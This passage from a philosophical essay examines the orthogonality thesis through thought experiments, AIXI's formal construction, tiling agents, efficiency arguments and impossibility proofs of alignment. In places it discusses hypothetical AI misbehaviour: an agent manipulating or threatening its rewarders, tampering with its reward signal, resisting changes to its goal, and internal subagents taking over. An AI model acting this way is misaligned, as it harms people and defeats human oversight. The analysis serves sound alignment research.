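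Chalmers also distinguishes first impressions from ideal reflection, whose conclusions no further reasoning could overturn. His guarantee applies only to positive conceiving that would survive such reflection. Nobody has reflected ideally on a superintelligence, so in practice, even on Chalmers's account, a thought experiment about one is evidence rather than proof.

Peter van Inwagen doubts that this evidence is worth much in unusual cases. In an example that the *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) retells, a scientist accepts the Nobel Prize for creating transparent iron and holds up a sample. Someone who pictures this may not have imagined transparent iron, even if they feel they have, because the scene would look the same if the sample were glass and the scientist a fraud. They would also have to imagine how iron could let light through and still be iron.

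Van Inwagen compares judging what is possible to judging distances by eye. Most people can tell roughly how far away a tree is, but nobody can do this for the Moon. Similarly, he thinks people are usually right that a table could have stood on the other side of the room, but have little idea whether exotic philosophical cases are possible.

Many descriptions of a paperclip maximiser lead the reader to picture a universe filling up with paperclips and add that a superintelligence is responsible, without picturing how its mind works. It is therefore slightly suspicious that Bostrom's sand-counting AI is easy to conceive, because imagining such a mind is easy when all the difficult parts are left out.

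However, demanding every detail would be unreasonable. A person can imagine a tiger with some definite number of stripes without picturing any particular number. *Modal epistemology made concrete*, which builds on Yablo's version of this distinction, proposes that we can use analogies with known cases to judge when we may leave details blank.

The Arbital entry gives one such analogy. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have little trouble working out how to make a lot of them. They would remember to eat, and they would do research if it led to better factories. A paperclip maximiser's planning therefore resembles something familiar, but we still have to imagine a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake and keeps wanting them as it becomes superintelligent.

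Van Inwagen's scepticism may also go too far. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, object that it relies on Yablo's account of how people know what is possible, and that this account has two problems. But whatever the right account is, an imagined scene is poor evidence that transparent iron is possible if the scene would look the same were it impossible.

### The brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5

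Opponents can object that these arguments prove too much. There are so many possible minds that some of them presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Every belief has causes, and different causes would have produced different beliefs. If this reasoning shows that there could be a brilliant paperclip maximiser, it seems to show equally well that there could be a brilliant mind that gets this sum wrong.

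The second mind, which believes that 2 + 2 = 5, becomes hard to imagine once the details are filled in. If it reasons consistently from that belief and can also count to four, it can work out that 2 + 2 = 4 and conclude that 4 = 5, then that 0 = 1, and then that every number equals zero. It could no longer tell one paperclip from a million or design a bridge that stays up. It might instead answer "five" when people ask but use four in all its calculations. That mind could be brilliant, but it is doubtful whether it believes that 2 + 2 = 5.

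The reply on Arbital begins by conceding that, for anyone who doesn't already accept orthogonality, the argument from the size of mind space supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The same is true of any Humean argument that relies only on different causes producing different judgements. Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 might exist and yet all be feeble, defective or very hard to specify, and these arguments don't rule out the same for minds that want paperclips.

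This is a large concession, because Bostrom's thesis is about intelligent agents with strange goals. If the size of mind space shows only that some mind wants paperclips, that mind might be very stupid. The argument then does not even show that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible.

The other arguments are stronger because beliefs and preferences play different parts in planning. As the Arbital entry puts it, there is no "better than" among the quarks, so changing an agent's preferences need not change its predictions about quarks. Two agents with the same knowledge can be equally good at science even if one wants paperclips and the other wants happy people. An agent that gets its sums wrong, however, will make different predictions and be at an obvious disadvantage.

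Beliefs and goals also respond differently to reflection. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green can see the point of looking up and changing its mind. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to check whether it should stop wanting paperclips, since it expects that stopping would lead to fewer of them. (The entry also appeals to explicit designs that accept any goal as an input. No one has an equally straightforward design for a capable agent that accepts any answer to 2 + 2.)

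The opponent can still ask why moral truths should be so different from arithmetical ones. If ignoring morality made a mind worse at thinking about everything else, a brilliant paperclip maximiser would be as dubious as a brilliant mind that cannot add. To press the objection, the opponent has to show that ignoring morality would have this effect.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

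Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while the claim that it could have any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without questioning it. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that, read this way, the two cannot be premises of the same argument.

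Müller and Cannon's best illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved version of a real Go-playing program. To be dangerous, it would have to think about more than the game. It might notice that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon say that, under the standard argument, the system can have thoughts like these but not others, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no good reason for this limit. If a system can consider its power supply, it should also be able to consider whether Go matters. An adult playing a child can do this, and may decide to lose because it is more important that they both enjoy the game.

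This is a good objection to anyone who imagines a superintelligence that can't think about its goals, but Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require this. AlphaGo+++ could have every thought on both of Müller and Cannon's lists. If its only final goal is to win at Go, it will judge any proposed change to that goal by how it affects its chances of winning, and a system that stopped caring about Go would presumably win less. In a summary of his paper, Dung compares this to someone who wants their football team to win. Losing that goal would be bad for the team, because the person might join the other side.

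Some of the supposedly forbidden thoughts would be useful. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that world domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights. A system that wanted to dominate the world would need to know this, since people who are suffering tend to resist. It would also know that stabbing someone hurts them, and it could know all this without concluding that it should leave people alone.

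Müller and Cannon anticipate a reply of this kind. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation could exist or be a threat. The questions about a superintelligence with no motivation are irrelevant here, because AlphaGo+++ is extremely motivated to win at Go. The real issue is whether a mind can have moral insight without moral motivation, and they leave that open.

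They also point out that people do revise their goals on reflection. Dung answers first that people's truly final goals may be basic drives such as eating and breathing, which they don't revise. This seems weak, as hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause. His second answer is that humans may differ from AIs, which allows that the thesis might be false of humans. That is a significant admission, but a thesis about possible agents could still be true.

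Dung's argument works best for an agent with exactly one final goal, because such an agent has nothing else to judge that goal by. An agent with several goals might well give one up when it conflicts with the others. In a thought experiment, one can stipulate that an agent has only one goal, but builders may not be able to make such an agent.

Müller and Cannon grant that a superintelligence with only instrumental intelligence is possible, though they have a "significant concern" that it would need to understand agents and ethical reflection. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, so they can accept that the combination he describes is logically possible while denying that it supports the usual argument for existential risk.

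### Moral realism and the machine that knows better

Some moral realists go further and argue that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence would discover them, just as it would discover mathematical facts. Once it understood that suffering is bad and that paperclips are worthless, it would stop making paperclips. On this view, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is like a superb biologist who rejects evolution. Such a biologist is easy to imagine if we ignore the question of how she became so good at biology.

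Dung discusses a precise version of the argument, which he attributes to Häggström. It has three premises:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Agents can know them (the denial of moral scepticism).
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism).

The argument that a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it needs both moral realism and internalism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung says that realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

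Many internalists hold only a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or provide motivation that something else can override. A superintelligence might not be normal or rational in these senses, or might have a stronger motive. Dung nevertheless grants the strong form of internalism and argues that it doesn't help the case against the orthogonality thesis.

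He considers an amoralist, for example a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that there could be such a person. They say that the professor's "I ought to help" is not a genuine moral judgement, because it lacks the motivation that a genuine one must have. They would say the same about a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. This is a claim about how to describe the machine, and it doesn't show that the machine is impossible.

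Dung's reply succeeds if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, as he thinks it is. A realist might instead make the more substantial claim that the professor and the machine lack some real knowledge. The dispute then depends on whether lacking that knowledge would make the machine worse at anything else. The Arbital entry describes a paperclip maximiser that can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about goodness, and has no gaps in its other predictions. If such a machine is possible, whatever it fails to understand makes no difference to its power.

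According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, so that removing the second ability would seriously impair the first. He cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, most superintelligences might turn out to be moral. But Railton doesn't claim that all of them would have to be, so his hypothesis is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom states it.

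Parfit's hedonist is a problem for the more ambitious realists. Parfit believed in objective reasons and thought the hedonist irrational, but he designed the case so that the man makes no factual mistake. If the case is coherent, learning more facts need not change the man's preferences. A person can therefore believe that some goals are objectively better than others and also that a brilliant mind might not care which ones are better.

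### If Hume was wrong

Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could still be true even if Hume was mistaken and some beliefs can motivate people without the help of any desire. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivate it to do. An agent might also become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be possible to build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and to make it pursue any goal.

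The first is the most convincing. An opponent would have to show that moral beliefs motivate every intelligent agent and always override its other motives. Realists can reply that people sometimes overcome even strong instincts by reflecting on them, but this would have to happen every time to rule out a paperclip maximiser.

The second is more awkward, because a superintelligence is supposed to outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, and moral philosophy is presumably one of them. Bostrom can answer that understanding moral facts might take a separate faculty, but he would then have to say that a superintelligence could lack it. The third comes close to assuming the conclusion. Bostrom says the thesis would still hold if the alien system could be built to pursue any given goal, but the two sides more or less disagree about whether such a system is possible.

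### From a malign mind to a benevolent one

The thought experiments give fairly good evidence that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible. People have described how it would plan, what it would do with moral knowledge and why it would refuse to change its goal, and these details fit together. This is stronger evidence than failing to notice a contradiction, but it is still far short of ideal reflection, because nobody can imagine the workings of a superintelligent mind in any depth.

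This evidence doesn't show whether such a mind is physically or practically possible. Someone can imagine a paperclip maximiser vividly without learning how much computation it would need or whether anyone could build it.

Much of the same reasoning applies to a benevolent superintelligence. It could predict how each plan would affect people as accurately as a paperclip maximiser could predict the number of paperclips. It would also have a reason to keep its goal. Arbital's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that people would die if he took it.

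A benevolent superintelligence is in one respect easier to defend, because the objections from reflection and from moral realism apply to a mind that is both highly intelligent and bad. If they succeed, they count in favour of a good one. But a mind that follows the true morality might not be good for humans. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and think a superintelligence might come to agree.

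In another respect it is harder to defend, because benevolence is much harder to imagine in detail than a desire for paperclips. Imagining a machine that cures diseases while crowds cheer is rather like imagining the scientist with the transparent iron, since a paperclip maximiser waiting for its chance might do the same things. To imagine the goal itself, one has to say what the machine would do when people's interests conflict, or when someone wants something that will hurt them, and each answer could introduce a contradiction that is hard to notice.

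A modest kind of benevolence avoids most of this difficulty. A superintelligence counts as benevolent if its final goals include the good of others, and it could have a rough concern for people and handle hard cases imperfectly, as kind people do. The evidence that such a mind is logically possible is about as good as the evidence that a paperclip maximiser is. The evidence is weaker for a machine that must satisfy every moral principle people find compelling, because nobody has shown that those principles are consistent with one another.

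## Formal constructions: from ideal agents to agents that could exist

A thought experiment can leave out how the imagined mind works, but a mathematical definition has to specify what the agent does in every situation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that AIXI, the best-known definition of an ideally intelligent agent, is the most intelligent agent possible that starts with no special knowledge of its environment. AIXI can be given a very wide range of goals, so it is better evidence than imagination that superintelligence is logically compatible with many goals. It is much harder to get from AIXI to an agent that could exist.

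### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an input x, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible before a final cycle m.

AIXI doesn't know what its environment is like, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. In cycle k it does the following:

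1. It discards every program q that would have produced different inputs from the ones it has received, given the actions it took.
2. It gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.
3. For every policy p (a rule for choosing actions), it works out the total reward V(p, q) that p would collect in environment q from now until cycle m.
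4. It finds the policy with the highest weighted total and takes that policy's next action.

As a formula, AIXI follows the policy

p* = argmax_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), where V(p, q) = r(x_k) + r(x_{k+1}) + … + r(x_m)

and the sum runs over the programs that survive the first step.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Policy A would earn a reward of 1 in the first program's environment only, and policy B would earn 10 in the second's only. A scores 0.125 and B about 0.31, so AIXI follows B even though it gives the first environment four times the weight.

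The goal enters only through r, the function that computes a reward from each input. If r valued B's inputs at 3 instead of 10, B's score would fall to about 0.09 and AIXI would follow A. The same programs would survive with the same weights, so AIXI's view of the world would not change. Armstrong points out that any goal whose achievement can be measured can supply a reward signal, and that AIXI's method works for any such signal.

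AIXI is supremely intelligent by Hutter's measure, which ranks policies by their expected reward under the weights above, because it maximises that quantity. Hutter expects, but has not proved, that AIXI would also do as well as possible in real environments. In one of his examples, the agent's first action leads either to reward forever or to no reward ever, and nothing indicates which. An agent that guesses wrong gets nothing, however intelligent it is. This problem has little to do with the choice of goal.

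### Goals about the agent's own inputs

Since r is a function of inputs, AIXI's final goal is always about its inputs. The Arbital entry warns that AIXI-tl, the computable version, cannot easily want diamonds to exist, and the same warning applies to AIXI. If AIXI gets a reward whenever its camera detects a paperclip, a photograph of a paperclip held in front of the lens will earn the same reward.

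The problem is more serious for benevolence. A builder might make the reward rise whenever people report that their lives are going well. AIXI could earn it by improving their lives, or by threatening them until they said so. Hutter notes that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He adds that an agent with nobody to manipulate might tamper with its own reward signal, though he thinks AIXI would probably resist this for the sake of its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs.

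AIXI therefore doesn't directly show that a benevolent superintelligence is logically possible, because such an agent must value people's good and not just inputs that usually accompany it. One could change the formula so that V scores what happens to the people inside each simulated world q. If benevolence is coherent, a function that does this presumably exists, which is enough for logical possibility. But nobody knows how to write a function that finds the people in an arbitrary computer program.

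### More computation than the universe has done

AIXI is incomputable, meaning no program can calculate its choices, however long it runs. Hutter designed a computable version, AIXI-tl, which considers only policies that are programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle.

Before it starts, AIXI-tl searches every possible proof of a certain length for proofs that some program never overestimates the reward it will get. It keeps each such program that is short enough. In each cycle it runs all the programs it kept and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. By Hutter's measure, which compares these estimates, AIXI-tl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

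There are about 2^l programs, so each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps. For l = 1,000, enough for only 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. He starts from a quantum limit on how many operations per second a given amount of energy allows, and applies it to all the matter within the cosmic horizon over about ten billion years.

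AIXI-tl would exceed this total in a single cycle once l reached about 400 bits, or 50 characters. By Lloyd's formula, the total grows with the square of the universe's age, so the universe would have to be about 10^90 times its current age to reach 10^301 operations. AIXI-tl's initial search for proofs would normally take longer still.

So AIXI-tl is not physically possible for any interesting value of l, and it cannot serve as an example of a superintelligence that could exist. This doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, since a better design might need far fewer steps.

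AIXI-tl also gets all its ability from the programs it runs. If no short, fast program is good at getting paperclips, AIXI-tl will not be either. Using AIXI-tl to prove that efficient paperclip maximisers exist would therefore require assuming that they do.

### Armstrong's ideal designer

Armstrong accepts that AIXI could not exist and tries to use it to reach agents that could. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, whose task is to design an AI that would achieve G in our world. It would design the most effective agent for G that real-world limits allow. This AI could exist even though its designer could not, so Armstrong concludes that it is the highly intelligent agent he was looking for.

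Armstrong is right that an impossible designer could produce a possible design, but the best possible agent for G might not be very good. If the super-agent designed the fastest possible spaceship, the ship would still be slower than light. If every physically possible agent that wants paperclips is rather stupid, the super-agent will design the least stupid of them. Armstrong's conclusion is conditional on the super-agent succeeding, but whether it would succeed is what he and his opponents disagree about.

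The most effective agent for achieving G might have a final goal other than G. A farmer who wants fewer rats gets a cat, which wants to hunt, not to protect the grain. Likewise, an ideal designer that wanted paperclips might find that the best real-world paperclip producer is an agent that wants something else and makes paperclips in pursuing it.

Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the thesis has to believe about some goal G. No efficient real-world algorithm could have G as its goal. A being with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to design one, as would a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources. No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a well-resourced human or alien society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.

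As Armstrong says, the later claims all derive from the first, so they don't add any evidence, but they do show how much the first claim implies. Someone who feels sure that no intelligent machine could want paperclips may not have noticed that this also rules out an intelligent paperclip-loving species evolving on any planet. Physicists can name the law that forbids faster-than-light travel, but nobody has named one that forbids highly intelligent paperclip maximisers, so it is fair to ask sceptics what the obstacle is.

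Armstrong thinks the claim about human societies contradicts everything we know about human nature. People can organise themselves to pursue almost anything, but a sceptic can reply that they often do it for pay or out of fear, in which case G is not their final goal.

This reply is weaker if G is the good of others. The people who eradicated smallpox were highly effective, and presumably many of them cared about its victims, not just their salaries. Although they were not a superintelligence, their success makes it hard to believe that wanting to help people is incompatible with being good at it.

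### The weak and strong forms

The Arbital entry distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some agent in the space of possible designs pursues it. A goal is tractable if an agent with enough reason to achieve it could work out how. Making paperclips is tractable. The entry's example of an intractable goal is to make a certain cryptographic code equal zero as often as possible, where the code is computed from the quantum state of the whole universe. No agent could work out how to do this, however strong its reason to try.

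The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as a superintelligence that aliens were paying to make them. This would be false if the first agent needed a mental blind spot to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it worse at planning. The paid superintelligence wouldn't need the blind spot, so it might be much more intelligent.

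The strong and weak forms differ over how much capability an agent loses, at equal resources, because it has one goal and not another. On the strong form, tractable goals cause no loss beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve them. The weak form puts no limit on the loss, so an agent as inefficient as AIXI-tl would be enough to make it true. Physical possibility falls between the two, because it allows a loss only if the agent could still run on the resources the universe contains.

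### Keeping a goal through self-modification

AIXI's formula never changes, so AIXI can't show whether an agent that can examine and rewrite its own goal would keep that goal. The Arbital entry concedes that, even given the simple formulas, reflection might lead every agent to the same goal, and reflective agents might have a large advantage over unreflective ones.

Researchers have tried to settle this by specifying "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goal and build further successors that share it too, like a repeating pattern of tiles. When a tiling agent considers new code for itself, it evaluates how well running that code would serve its current goal.

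An agent cannot check every decision that a more intelligent successor will make, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

By early 2017, according to the entry, this work had produced specifications of agents that could reflect on themselves fully, keep their goals and cope with uncertainty about mathematics. All the specifications left the choice of goal open. However, the agents' computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If this meant exactly 2^(2^n) steps for a proposition of size n, a proposition of size 9 would take about 10^154 steps, again more than Lloyd's limit for the universe.

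The entry uses this work to challenge the view that all AIs will inevitably come to value all sapient life. Anyone who holds this view has to claim that researchers can make these procedures efficient for an agent that protects life but not for one that maximises paperclips, which is hard to believe. The challenge is weaker against someone who thinks only that some goals take more resources to pursue than others.

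The commenter who called one form of the thesis "true-but-useless" was not convinced by arguments from stability. The commenter said that an agent might try to keep its preferences but be unable to become very powerful while doing so. An example is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap until it had no money left, and it would stay poor as long as it insisted on keeping these preferences.

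Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knew of that depends on orthogonality still works if circular preferences are excluded. This seems right, but the commenter's real worry was that intelligence might rule out other goals for reasons nobody has discovered yet.

### What a goal might cost

In the comments under the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano thought that the only robust argument for orthogonality was that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal. He found even this "a bit dicey", and objected that it has no bearing on efficiency. An agent with unlimited computing power, unlike a real one, can waste nearly all of it and still be unbeatable, so the fact that AIXI accepts any r doesn't show that real agents with different goals would be equally capable.

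He suggested several ways an agent's goal could affect its efficiency. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which promote their own spread instead of the agent's goal. Controlling them would take constant effort. An agent that simply wanted influence could put less effort into this, because it would care less which of its processes prevailed.

Another possibility is that some useful algorithms can optimise only what the agent senses. An agent that cared about the outside world might have to spend a fixed fraction of its resources on redirecting those algorithms.

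Finally, a system may be unable to pursue a goal well unless knowledge of the goal is present throughout it. If a company with thousands of offices aims only to sell as many tins of paint as possible, the staff in every office can remember that. If its aim takes a thousand pages to explain, each office needs a copy, or its staff have to keep ringing headquarters. Christiano thought that, for this sort of reason, agents with more complex goals might have to do at least slightly more work. That would put benevolent agents at a disadvantage, because benevolence is a more complex goal than counting paperclips.

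These are guesses, as Christiano made clear. He thought the more important point was that "we really don't know what's going on here".

Yudkowsky asked whether orthogonality would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had been assuming something stricter, that the relative efficiency would approach 100 per cent as agents became more sophisticated. His toy race, in which luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two, shows how much a 5 per cent loss would matter. If one project is e times as efficient as the other, its chance of winning is

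P = Φ(log₂ e / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The logarithm expresses the handicap in doublings, and √2 is the standard deviation, also in doublings, of the difference between the two projects' luck. At 50 per cent efficiency, log₂ e is −1, so P = Φ(−0.71), or about 24 per cent.

Christiano gave only the figure of 48 per cent for a 5 per cent handicap, but the rest follow from his assumptions. He also noted that the handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. The last column shows what happens if the winner is the project with the better average over 100 independent draws, measured in doublings:

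| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning on one draw | Chance of winning on the average of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 48% | 30% |
| 50% | 24% | About one in a trillion |
| 10% | 1% | Effectively zero |

Christiano thought a 5 per cent loss would be regrettable but far from catastrophic, though it could easily be decisive in a long contest where luck plays little part. The loss matters less if the projects coordinate, and he hoped for at least a little coordination.

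A superintelligence could be physically possible even if its goal made it too inefficient to build in practice. Lloyd estimates, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed some 10^31 operations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a superintelligence with the goal that takes the least computation to pursue would need that many. A benevolent one could need 10^89 times as many without exceeding his limit for the universe. But a fairly ordinary loss of efficiency could make a benevolent superintelligence infeasible for a builder with determined rivals.

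### Taylor's oblique alternative

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) she calls full convergence "diagonal" and her own view "oblique". She guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees from diagonal, and one commenter guessed 60 degrees, but Taylor admits it is unclear what she is measuring.

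Taylor takes the strong form to imply something about the length of programs:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

She expects this to fail because goals can reuse concepts the intelligence already contains. For example, an agent that relies heavily on geometry might need very little extra code to value symmetrical shapes. Some pairings of intelligence and goal would then be simpler than others, and probably more common. This is a reasonable objection to the strong form, but it doesn't suggest any pairing is impossible.

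She also argues that the separation between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent. Taking an umbrella is worth 10 to them if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. The expected values are 5.2 and 4.8, so they take the umbrella. If we double the odds they give to rain, which raises its probability to a third, and halve the value of everything that happens in the rain, the expected values become about 4.3 and 4.0. Both shrink by the same factor, so the person still takes the umbrella, and nobody could tell from their choice which beliefs and values they had.

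Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. The argument doesn't undermine the claim that such agents can exist, because an agent that behaves like a paperclip maximiser is equally dangerous under either description.

Her argument that intelligence changes an agent's picture of what exists is more worrying for anyone who wants a benevolent AI. People express goals in terms of such a picture, and a more intelligent agent will have a better one, in which the old terms may not refer to anything definite. Even "paperclip" could become unclear. The sceptical commenter on Arbital asked whether a paperclip maximiser might stretch the definition once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. A benevolent AI would have the same trouble with "person". If it learned to copy minds, its original goal might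 not determine whether deleting one of two identical copies counts as killing someone.

Taylor has worked for some time on how to translate old goals into a new picture of the world. She knows of no satisfactory way to do it and doubts that there is one. A commenter replied that this is very weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Another commenter thought that arbitrarily intelligent agents could in principle have any coherent goal, provided the goal is expressed in terms that closely match reality. If so, the weak form of the orthogonality thesis survives. But people's values are expressed in human terms, so anyone building an agent with those values would still have to translate them.

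Another of Taylor's arguments resembles Christiano's worry about internal processes. When an AI runs a huge search over programs, it may find one that is itself a capable agent with its own goal, and this agent may take over. Taylor concludes that simple ways of dividing an AI into beliefs and values are likely to fail once it has enough computing power. One commenter was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against such takeovers, but nobody has shown that they can.

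In the comments, Taylor says she thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with existing human values. If she is right, nobody could build a superintelligence that wanted exactly what people want now. A benevolent superintelligence might still be possible, because an agent could learn more and change its ideas about what is good for people while still caring about them, as parents do with their children.

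### Specialised agents

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* examines the resources needed to keep an agent's goals separate from the rest of it. His argument is about orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, rather than orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build an AI to pursue any goal.

An agent that is fully orthogonal at runtime has a separate world model, planner and reward function. The planner uses the model to predict what each action would lead to and the reward function to rank the results. Anyone can replace the reward function without changing the other two parts. AIXI works roughly like this, and is an extreme example of how much computation such planning can require.

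Instead of planning from scratch each time, many practical systems learn which actions tend to earn reward. They are like a bus driver who has memorised one route, whereas a full planner is like a taxi driver who has learned the whole city and works out every journey. These systems need to know much less than a full planner, but a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another, and the system may have permanently lost information that was irrelevant to the first.

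Commenters objected that the thesis was always about design, and one was confused until they read the footnote where Millidge drew the distinction. Millidge accepted the point and promised to move the footnote into the main text. A specialised benevolent AI would not be a counterexample to the thesis. If its builders gave it the right goal from the beginning, it could benefit from specialisation as much as any other AI.

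Superintelligence limits how far this specialisation can go. A system that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task can't have thrown away most of what it could know about the world, whatever its goal is. Millidge treats this as a trade-off and says the important question is how steep the trade-off is at the levels of ability near-term AI might reach.

His argument matters most to builders who hope to produce the intelligence first and choose the goal afterwards. If goals and skills develop together, these builders may not be able to replace a capable system's bad goal without losing some of its capability. They would have to retrain at least part of the system, which takes time and money that a rival may be spending on something else.

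## Impossibility proofs: which possibility they deny

Nobody has named a law of physics that prevents intelligent machines from having particular goals, but several writers claim to have proved that an aligned superintelligence (roughly, one that does what its builders want) cannot exist. A valid proof would be more conclusive than any failed project, but it would rule out only what its conclusion describes, which may be much narrower than benevolent superintelligence in general. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sorted such theorems into five groups and found that some are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

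### A checker for every program

Many of these proofs use Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how long its code is or who wrote it. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that a "judge" already exists, a function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if the judge would accept its output for every input. A program that always gives the same harmless reply is aligned, and a program that sometimes gives a harmful one is not, so the theorem applies.

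Suppose a checker correctly labels every program "aligned" or "misaligned". A programmer can then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. The program does something harmful if the result is "aligned" and behaves perfectly if the result is "misaligned". The checker's label is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- No checker is right about every program.
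- No program is aligned.

The theorem establishes the first, and the second does not follow. In fact the theorem could not apply if the second were true, because it requires at least one program that has the property. If no possible program were a benevolent superintelligence, it would be easy to decide whether a given program was one, since the answer would always be "no". So anyone who really proved this question undecidable would also have proved that a benevolent superintelligence is logically possible. (Nobody has done so. The aligned program in the example above is about as intelligent as a doorbell.)

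*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the result to agents that interact with their surroundings, by treating the whole history of the interaction as the program's output. The theorem is then harder to avoid, but it still rules out only a universal checker.

### Programs built to be checked

A builder needs only one good program and a proof about it, not a checker that works on every program. Similarly, a surveyor may be able to certify a bungalow that follows a standard plan without being able to assess every conceivable building. A checker that can answer "don't know" may also be right every time it gives a verdict, and the builder can discard any program the checker doesn't approve.

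Melo and colleagues recommend starting with components already proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve the property. This yields infinitely many provably aligned programs. They also note that an ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all.

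Even for a short text, the number of possibilities exceeds Lloyd's limit for the universe, so trying them all is usually hopeless, for the same reason that running AIXI-tl is. The check is therefore logically possible but physically impossible, at least by brute force.

An easier method is to run the judge on each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless default. The resulting system is aligned by construction, but only by the judge's criteria. Melo and colleagues admit that the judge is hard to define. The filter also doesn't make the system benevolent, because a paperclip maximiser behind it would still have the goal of making paperclips.

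Guarantees of this kind can also fail when someone runs the network in a loop, as AI agents do, because the loop might never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop, or a goal with a growing penalty for time:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that eventually exceeds any possible reward. They compare an AI without such a limit to the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until the house floods. They add that guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it, because a machine can still do something terrible before it stops.

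### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that if a system can rewrite its own code, a proof about one version may not apply to later versions. He accepts that anyone could in principle check a fixed, finite system, although in the worst cases this could take an impractical amount of computation, as solving chess would. But no procedure can certify safety across finite systems of every size, and he thinks a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers whichever of these systems it becomes.

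His main theorem concerns a rule Φ that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x). He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every x whether

x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe

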